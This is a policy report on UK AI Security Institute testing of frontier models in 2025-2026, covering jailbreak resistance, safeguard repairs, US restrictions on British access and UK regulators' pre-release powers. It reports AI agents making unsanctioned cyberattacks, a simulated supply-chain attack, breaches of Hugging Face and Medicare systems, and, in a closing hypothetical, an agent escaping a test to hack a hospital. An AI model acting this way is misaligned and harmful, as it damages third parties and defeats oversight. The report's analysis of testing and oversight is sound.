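OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developer intends. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Both results can be true, because a model may misbehave less often in everyday work and still go further when it is stuck on a hacking task with its filters off. A government that saw only OpenAI's figures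 would have had good reason to think the problem was shrinking.

### How close were these tests to the released products?

Several of the tests were on model versions that the public could not use. "Classifiers" in the table are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

| Test and date of publication | Before or after release? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before any public release | Not stated |
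| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | After the April announcement, with the model still closed to the public | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Not stated in AISI's May post | Not stated in AISI's May post |
| Seven models with live internet access, August 2026 | Not tied to a release | Cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation, September 2026 | Tested before release, published 25 days after it | Cyber classifiers off |
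| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra tested before release, published about two weeks after it; timing of the GPT-6 Astra test not stated | Cyber safeguards off |

The tests with safeguards off measured the underlying models, so they leave open how much of the same help a customer could get.

### How well do safeguards hold?

The main public evidence is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on more than 30 systems. AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work across a wide range of harmful requests. It found one for every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

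AISI compared how long its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. The earlier system took them 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI did not name the systems or say whether it tested them before release.

That improvement was real but uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely available methods, and protection was usually weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributed strong protection mainly to the effort a company had put in, which suggests that outside testing could improve protection where a company is willing to act.

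The same report includes evidence of why the safeguards matter. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those using a frontier model as for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Someone who can write a feasible procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

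Some of these findings are now out of date. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but four months later Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. That December report also estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means that task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year rather than just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could no longer measure their limits properly because they succeeded at almost all of its longest tasks.

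In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the work, hours of expert labour, including the seven-hour figure, become a less reliable measure of how safe a product is. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison comes from the company's own testing programme.

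### Which safeguards did developers repair?

The clearest evidence that testing changed something comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It describes how AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, while others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers. The two teams met roughly once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

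Anthropic gave a similar account on the same day in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers examined several versions of the classifiers protecting models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched several weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its whole safeguard system instead of blocking that single method.

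These accounts count as evidence that the testing had an effect, because they describe particular faults and what the companies did about them. But AISI can't take all the credit. Anthropic did not separate AISI's findings from those of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI alone found the two ChatGPT Agent security flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and might have found some of the same problems without AISI.

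Both companies and the governments had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. AISI welcomed the two companies' accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credited the improvements to CAISI's work with AISI. Neither company dated the individual repairs, so it isn't possible to tell which were in place when a model launched. The systems were still vulnerable after the repairs, since AISI reported three months later that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

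Narayan, the AI minister, made a broader claim when the Trends Report came out, describing the work as helping to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reported. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. The 2025 cases partly support Narayan's claim, but they can't show how often AISI's findings lead to a fix or how often developers leave known weaknesses in place.

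### Did a test delay or limit a release?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned a delay in its 2025 account. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while it was working with AISI.

Mythos Preview looks like the release AISI is most likely to have influenced, but there is no public evidence that AISI's findings changed Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Anthropic said it did so because of its own concern about the model's hacking ability, and announced this before AISI had published its results. AISI may have shared its findings privately beforehand.

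OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections after concluding that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases this conclusion on the company's own investigation. It traces the first of the stricter internal controls to an incident in which OpenAI agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests. AISI's results might have added to the case for caution, but OpenAI did not attribute the protections to them.

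The Italian site Punto Informatico reported in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* that OpenAI had suspended the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for "precisely this reason". The phrase followed a description of AISI's simulated attacks and of the possibility that safeguards would not be enough for future models. The site gave no source, and AISI's published test was of GPT-6 Astra, so the report does not establish that AISI caused the suspension.

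The most recent case is equally unclear. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. AISI deliberately tests without cyber safeguards, so this difference is not evidence that its results led to the stricter safeguards.

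An influence of this kind could exist without leaving a trace, because developers don't have to explain a postponed launch.

### Changes beyond the models

AISI's July incident had a more visible effect on testing itself. AISI tightened its control of internet access, began introducing live monitoring, and planned an outside review by METR, an American research non-profit. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of third-party tests, including requests to lower safeguards or allow internet access.

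The Zero Energy results also reached people who could act on them without the developer's help. AISI shared them with the Prime Minister before he called for a clear line on human control of AI, TRT Haber reported. The NCSC advised organisations to reassess their defences, to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to deal with security flaws within hours instead of days.

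## What happened when the United States restricted British access in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days, though AISI had already tested both. In September AISI missed the pre-release test of an important American model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold other new models from it. On 12 October a minister said that AISI was testing the latest models. The June order is well documented, but much of the September account comes from anonymous officials.

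### The June export order

A US executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing very capable models before release (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, only to selected organisations, including about 150 new ones in 15 countries.

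At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend every foreign national's access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

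The order took the form of an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a general rule. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* traces the legal basis to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. American law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States.

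This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The legal basis was uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has "exported" anything when someone abroad types a question and a model on an American computer replies.

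The reason for the order was also disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the letter gave no details. The company called the problem narrow, and Hoefer notes that at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work regarded it as defensive research. Another account, from a single source, was that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. One department could therefore cut off access for the rest of the world without review by other agencies.

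The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of those partners were American. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

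### Did the June order affect AISI?

The order came too late to stop AISI's pre-release tests. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had also advised companies and regulators on how to prepare. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took that access away within days, Chatham House reported.

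AISI may still have lost access to the models for a time. Its British staff are foreign nationals under American law, so the order's wording covered them, and the minister did not claim an exemption. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was still allowed to test Mythos 5 while the model was restricted to selected American organisations, but gives no dates. AISI was running Mythos 5 in July, when the model carried out most of the unsanctioned attacks that AISI later disclosed, so any gap was short.

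During the Lords debate, one peer claimed that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model but did not respond to the rest of the claim. If the peer was right, the British government knew about weaknesses before the launch but had no power to delay it. The American government took the model off the market in an evening after hearing of a weakness, though nobody has shown that it was one AISI had found.

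### Mythos 5.1 goes only to Americans

British officials were worried about access before the next restriction. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to a Russian-language summary by Minval Politika, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. British banks had already had to wait for Mythos Preview that year.

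On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to bring in other partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

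The best public source on which models AISI had access to is a September letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee. As a signed letter to Parliament, it carries more weight than an anonymous briefing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the main passages. De Zoete confirmed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On Mythos 5.1, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was talking to its industry partners, including Anthropic, every day.

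The letter therefore describes a gap at one company. It also places AISI in the same position as every other foreign organisation, so a quarrel between Anthropic and AISI is a less likely explanation. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic acted by choice or at Washington's request. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected a request but had no confirmation. As eWeek pointed out, AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 despite the American restrictions on it, and Anthropic had not explained why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

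The timing was unfortunate for AISI, which had just reported on Mythos 5's unsanctioned attacks. Anthropic said the new version, Mythos 5.1, was better behaved. eWeek reported that in the company's simulations it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. AISI was well placed to check the claimed improvement but did not have the model.

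Parliament also had trouble getting information. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had only just received a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. The letter doesn't mention Mythos 5.1, but it shows that the committee could not quickly question the only British body that knew which models were arriving.

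### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to either news organisation.

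The request very probably happened, since anonymous officials in both governments described it. Its terms are much less certain. Nobody has published a document or said when the request began, and Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed. No similar account described what OpenAI did.

Newspapers soon described the request in stronger language. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a "ban" and says that it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Both statements go further than the evidence. "Ban" suggests a legal order like the one in June, and no report identifies one in September. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, so the request could explain that decision only if officials had made it before then.

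A senior American official told Politico that access was restricted because the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. The official said this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and that the companies were American. This seems inconsistent with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing that model.

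The argument has some force for models that are very good at finding security flaws. Each additional organisation with access is another possible route for a leak, and American companies need time to repair their systems. In response, an AISI spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. AISI's testing in 2025 supports this, since it helped OpenAI and Anthropic repair safeguards that protect their American and British customers.

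The two governments could meet both concerns by testing at the same time, as they did with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Testing in sequence leaves less time for whichever government goes second. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and American agencies take the full 30 days in the June executive order. AISI then has ten days, too few for its full expert testing. If the developer finishes only 30 days before launch, AISI gets the model on launch day.

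After a launch, AISI can use the public product like any other customer. But it still needs the developer's help to test the model without its filters, and the American request could affect that help too.

### Access resumes in October

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept working during the dispute and published its simulation results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It did that work using access it had received before the restriction became public, so the results are little evidence of whether it was still receiving new models.

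On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan, the AI minister, said in London the next day that AISI scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune reported that he described weeks of talks to "retain" access, held with the US government and the developers at the King's gathering of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. LBC credited his lobbying with reversing the American decision.

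Narayan chose the word "retain" carefully. As The Indian Express noted, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and announcing that it had regained access would have meant admitting a loss. Gemini 4 Argon was also an awkward example, because it is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement did not list the other models. On its own, it shows that AISI had access to at least one new American model, but not whether Anthropic had resumed sharing.

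OpenAI later provided stronger evidence when it let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it in November. There is no comparable public confirmation that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the restriction lasted 17 days. That matches the time between Politico's story on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so the figure probably reflects when the public heard about the restriction rather than how long it lasted. AISI's known gap in access began with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal.

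### Access that needs two permissions

AISI had always depended on developers to share their models. The events of 2026 showed that it also depends on the US government to let them. Companies' promises to Britain don't bind the US government, so a company that intends to keep its promises could still be unable to hand over a model. This could happen even with Google DeepMind's written offer of "priority technical access", if the US government imposed a licence requirement on Gemini. Whether a British statute would have helped depends on how far it could bind companies based abroad.

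The September request seems to have worked without legal force, and the June order may explain why. Anthropic had already lost the use of its two newest products within hours of receiving a letter, so it had good reason to cooperate when officials asked. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. An informal request is also harder to challenge than a formal order. Bloomberg published the June letter within four days, and members of Congress could question Kessler about it, but in September the British government had no published decision to contest.

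The United States has its own reasons to use this power sparingly. In an August 2026 letter, US senators warned that sudden restrictions could lead customers to avoid American models and allies to doubt that the models would be available when needed. They thought Chinese developers, whose models are cheap and easy to obtain, could benefit. But this concern applies mainly to paying customers. Washington could keep allowing sales to British companies while delaying AISI's access, at little commercial cost.

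One British response is to become harder to exclude. In the June debate the minister described £1.6 billion of spending on AI, most of it for hardware, as a way to make technologies that other countries can't do without. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, wanted the government to pay for a British model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. A British model could keep some services running if American ones became unavailable, but AISI couldn't use it to find out what the next American model can do.

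Sharing results with allies might reduce the impact of another interruption in access. In mid-October, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on frontier AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. But an American rule against sharing models with foreigners would shut out both countries.

AISI's exclusion would also matter more if the American reviewers kept their findings to themselves, because people outside the US government might then learn nothing from a review that American agencies carried out alone. In November the Associated Press reported that AISI's American counterpart had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Two former officials said the White House had recently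 asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that this would let politicians change or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

Narayan acknowledged the uncertainty in October, saying that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI should expand work that doesn't require early access, such as developing its open-source testing software and helping to set standards for British testing firms. That would make AISI useful even when it is denied access, but it would still have to wait until a withheld model launched to find out what the model can do.

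## What can regulators outside finance demand before a model is released?

Three regulators outside finance can legally demand information from an AI developer before it releases a model. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can ask about personal data, Ofcom about the online services it regulates, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about competition and consumers. None of them can demand a model just to test its hacking ability. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in its final stages in Parliament at the start of December 2026, would add powers over AI incidents, mostly for use after they happen.

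In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan, the AI minister, whether developers had to meet any conditions, such as disclosure, before deploying a system. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had no single answer covering every set of rules. The table gives the main powers under each Act. Where it gives two maximum fines, the higher applies.

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it reach an unreleased model? | Maximum penalty |
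|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO information notice (Data Protection Act 2018, section 142) | Organisations that handle personal data; anyone else only in certain investigations | The ICO reasonably needs the information for its work | Yes, where personal data is involved | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| ICO assessment notice (same Act, section 146) | Organisations that handle personal data | The ICO wants to check that they comply with data protection law | Yes, where personal data is involved | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
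| Impact assessment and duty to consult the ICO (UK GDPR, Articles 35 and 36) | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | A planned use is likely to put people at high risk; they must consult if a high risk would remain | Yes, where personal data is involved | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom information notice (Online Safety Act 2023, section 100) | Online services, and others who appear to hold relevant information | Ofcom needs the information for its online safety work | Only if the model bears on that work | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; ignoring a notice can also be a crime |
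| Online safety risk assessment (same Act, sections 9 and 26) | Services where users share content, and search services | The service plans a significant change to its design or operation | Yes, if the service plans to add the model | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| CMA information notice (Competition Act 1998, Enterprise Act 2002) | Anyone with relevant information | The CMA has opened an investigation or market study | Only if the model is relevant to the case | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |
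| CMA power to require a test (Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, section 69) | Mainly large technology firms that the CMA has designated | The CMA needs the result for its work on digital markets | Possibly, if the firm plans to use the model in a designated activity | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |

### Personal data and the ICO

The ICO can question a developer during training, because the web text developers train on contains a great deal of information about identifiable people.

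An information notice is a written demand with a deadline. An assessment notice requires the organisation to let ICO staff inspect its documents and equipment, and may require it to let them onto its premises to watch it process data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows the ICO to call for a technical report and to summon people for interview. These powers are for checking compliance with data protection law, so the ICO would struggle to justify asking whether a model can hack into a water company. It could ask a developer what personal data went into the model, what legal basis the developer had for using it, whether the model repeats it to users, and how the company protects the data it holds.

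The rules on impact assessments come from the UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's data protection regulation. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write down what it plans to do, what could go wrong for those people and how it will reduce the danger. It has to consult the ICO only if it concludes that a high risk would remain after these steps. A developer that believes its precautions are good enough can therefore proceed without consulting the ICO, although the ICO can later challenge that judgement.

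When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system, Narayan pointed to another part of data protection law. The 2025 Act sets conditions for automated decisions about people, such as rejecting a loan application without human involvement. He said nobody should deploy a system that makes such decisions without meeting those conditions. Whether they apply depends on how an organisation uses a model, so a bank would have to meet them with a simple scoring formula as well as with a frontier model.

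In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the ICO told Reuters that it carries out "regular proactive supervisory engagement with AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic", and that it was "monitoring developments closely". ITPro described this as the ICO "looking into" the two companies, which sounds more like an investigation than the statement does. The ICO did not announce a formal notice or allege a breach. It also did not say whether its regular contact with the companies covers unreleased models.

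### Online services and Ofcom

The Online Safety Act can apply to a company with no British office if its service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. But it covers only search services, sites that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another, so a chatbot that is none of these can fall outside it.

Services that the Act does cover must assess risks before they make a significant change. If a social network planned to build a new model into its messaging app, it would first have to consider whether the model could expose users to illegal content or harm children, but it wouldn't need Ofcom's approval. The assessment would probably reveal little about hacking, because the Act's priority offences include terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud but not computer misuse.

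Ofcom has unusually strong powers to demand information. It can require a regulated service to run a test and let Ofcom's staff watch the results remotely. It can also demand information from anyone else who appears to hold it, which might include the company supplying the social network's new model. Ofcom could therefore see an unreleased model at work if it needed the information for its online safety duties. It may also learn about models informally. Narayan told the committee that the AI Security Institute (AISI) often speaks to Ofcom.

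In 2026 ministers gained the power to bring more chatbots under the Act. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that the government sought this power in order to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson said the government would first consult and then ask both Houses to approve regulations. The power therefore places no duty on developers until ministers use it.

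The Lords also voted in March, by 203 to 148, for a stricter proposal from Baroness Kidron, which would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing whether it might promote or advise on terrorism. This came much closer to regulating a dangerous ability before release, but it needed the Commons' agreement to become law. Hanson objected that the offence would apply only to companies based in the UK. If so, it would have missed most frontier developers.

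### Competition and the CMA

The CMA can demand information from most companies only when it has an open case. Under the Competition Act, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, such as price-fixing. It can also demand information during a merger inquiry or a formal study of a market. The results of a developer's tests of its model's hacking ability would rarely be relevant to such a case.

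The CMA can also require a large technology firm to carry out a specified demonstration or test if it has given the firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. To qualify, the firm must have substantial and entrenched power in that activity and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. If Google planned to put a new model into its search results, the CMA could require it to test before launch how the change would affect rival websites. However, the CMA left Google's Gemini assistant out of the search designation at the time, and it could not use this power to require a test of whether the model can write malicious software.

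The CMA also enforces consumer law. If a developer advertised a chatbot as safe while knowing that its safeguards didn't work, the CMA could investigate the claim as misleading, but normally only after customers had seen the advertisement.

### Why the NCSC can advise but not compel

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has more expertise in hacking than any of these regulators, but no power to make a company show it a model. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, its parent agency, GCHQ, gives advice and assistance on protecting information, but the Act doesn't oblige companies to take the advice or answer questions. GCHQ can also obtain warrants to intercept communications or enter computer systems, but these are for intelligence work and would be a very poor way to supervise product launches.

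Like AISI, the NCSC benefits from having no regulatory powers, because a company under attack can admit its mistakes to a body that can't fine it. In a 2023 agreement with the ICO, the NCSC promised not to pass on information from an organisation it was helping unless that organisation consented.

The NCSC has the disadvantage of depending on persuasion. When the government introduced its cyber security Bill, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged all organisations to follow the NCSC's guidance, according to the UK government's *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*. The Bill would give regulators more power over organisations that ignore good practice, but the NCSC would remain mainly an adviser that receives incident reports.

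### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update cyber security rules from 2018. It passed its third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026, and the Lords examined it in detail in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Lords added a clause about AI agents, and MPs debated the Bill again in late November. It was still not law at the start of December, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

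The existing rules cover operators of essential services in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists the additions:

- **Managed service providers.** These are companies that run other organisations' IT. The ICO would regulate some of the medium and large ones.
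- **Data centres.** The Bill covers those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for its own needs. Ofcom would be the operational regulator, as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains.
- **Large load controllers.** These organisations remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity use by consumer appliances.
- **Critical suppliers.** Regulators could designate a company that supplies any of the others if disruption to its business would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

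According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover any company that provides a relevant service in the UK, even if it has no office there. The Bill does not list AI developers, so a developer would have to qualify in some other way, for example as a critical supplier.

Organisations covered by the Bill would have to tell their regulator and the NCSC about a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Ministers could also order them to take particular precautions, such as isolating a risky network, against a threat to national security. As introduced, the Bill set the top fine for serious breaches of its ordinary duties at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

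### The AI amendments

The government at first opposed including AI in the Bill. On 5 February 2026 a minister asked an MP to withdraw amendments on AI, arguing that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out one source of risk would give that source too much weight, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The government changed its position after the summer's incidents.

On 12 October, Narayan promised amendments to deal with "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered threats, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Organisations would identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and serious AI incidents would be properly reviewed. The government was more cautious in its press release that day, saying only that it would "explore strengthening" the Bill and other laws (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And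 The US)*, 2026).

The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and an industry consultation would follow, so it may have little effect for some time after the Bill becomes law.

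Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On this reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power, which would let the government gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

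Miller's reading fits the government's stated purpose better. But he runs a company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. The later regulations could also still widen the power, and ministers have not made the power's scope very clear. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

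Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. She argued that a reporting duty would need to come with live monitoring of agents.

Another group of amendments covers companies that buy technology. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Holmes said these would let ministers set up a scheme that might require companies to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. This could stop a power company from buying a risky AI product, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the product to everyone else.

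### Six weeks before a launch

Suppose an American developer with no UK office has just finished training a model with strong hacking ability. Its engineers are already using the model internally. The company plans to release it as a chatbot in six weeks, which would be its first product in Britain. It hasn't offered the model to AISI.

On day 1, the developer may not have to tell any of these regulators that the model exists. They might hear about it from a journalist, a whistleblower or another part of government, but until they do, they have no reason to use their powers.

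If the ICO did hear about it that day, it could send an information notice asking about the training data. The developer might reply that British data protection law doesn't apply yet, because the law covers a company with no UK establishment only if it uses data about people in the UK to offer them goods or services, or to monitor their behaviour. The planned British launch would help the ICO's argument but might not be enough. The ICO would have a stronger case if the developer already had British customers and had trained the model on their conversations.

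Timing would be a second problem. An ordinary information notice can't require an answer until the 28 days for an appeal have passed, which leaves about two weeks before launch. In an urgent case, the ICO can shorten this to as little as 24 hours. If the developer decided it had to consult the ICO about a high-risk use of data, the ICO would have eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 weeks in a complex case. Even if the developer asked on day 1, the eight weeks would end two weeks after the planned launch. The law requires consultation before the risky processing starts, and the developer may have started some of it months ago, when it began training.

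Ofcom could do less in those six weeks. If the chatbot searches the live web, it will probably count as a search service once people in Britain can use it. But a new service has three months to complete its first risk assessment, so the deadline would fall around day 132. Ofcom might be able to ask questions earlier if a social network it already regulates was preparing to install the same model.

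The CMA would probably have no reason to contact the developer. Even if the company were large enough for strategic market status, the investigation to designate it could take nine months. The NCSC could call on day 1 and ask how well the model can hack, which is the most useful question, but the developer could decline to answer.

Suppose that on day 20 one of the company's internal agents escapes from a test and breaks into a British hospital's network. If the Bill were in force, a hospital trust covered by it would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours. Ministers might then use the new AI clause to ask how the developer lost control. The ICO could also investigate if the agent had reached patients' records. The authorities would then have a legal reason to ask about an unreleased model's hacking ability, but only after the attack.

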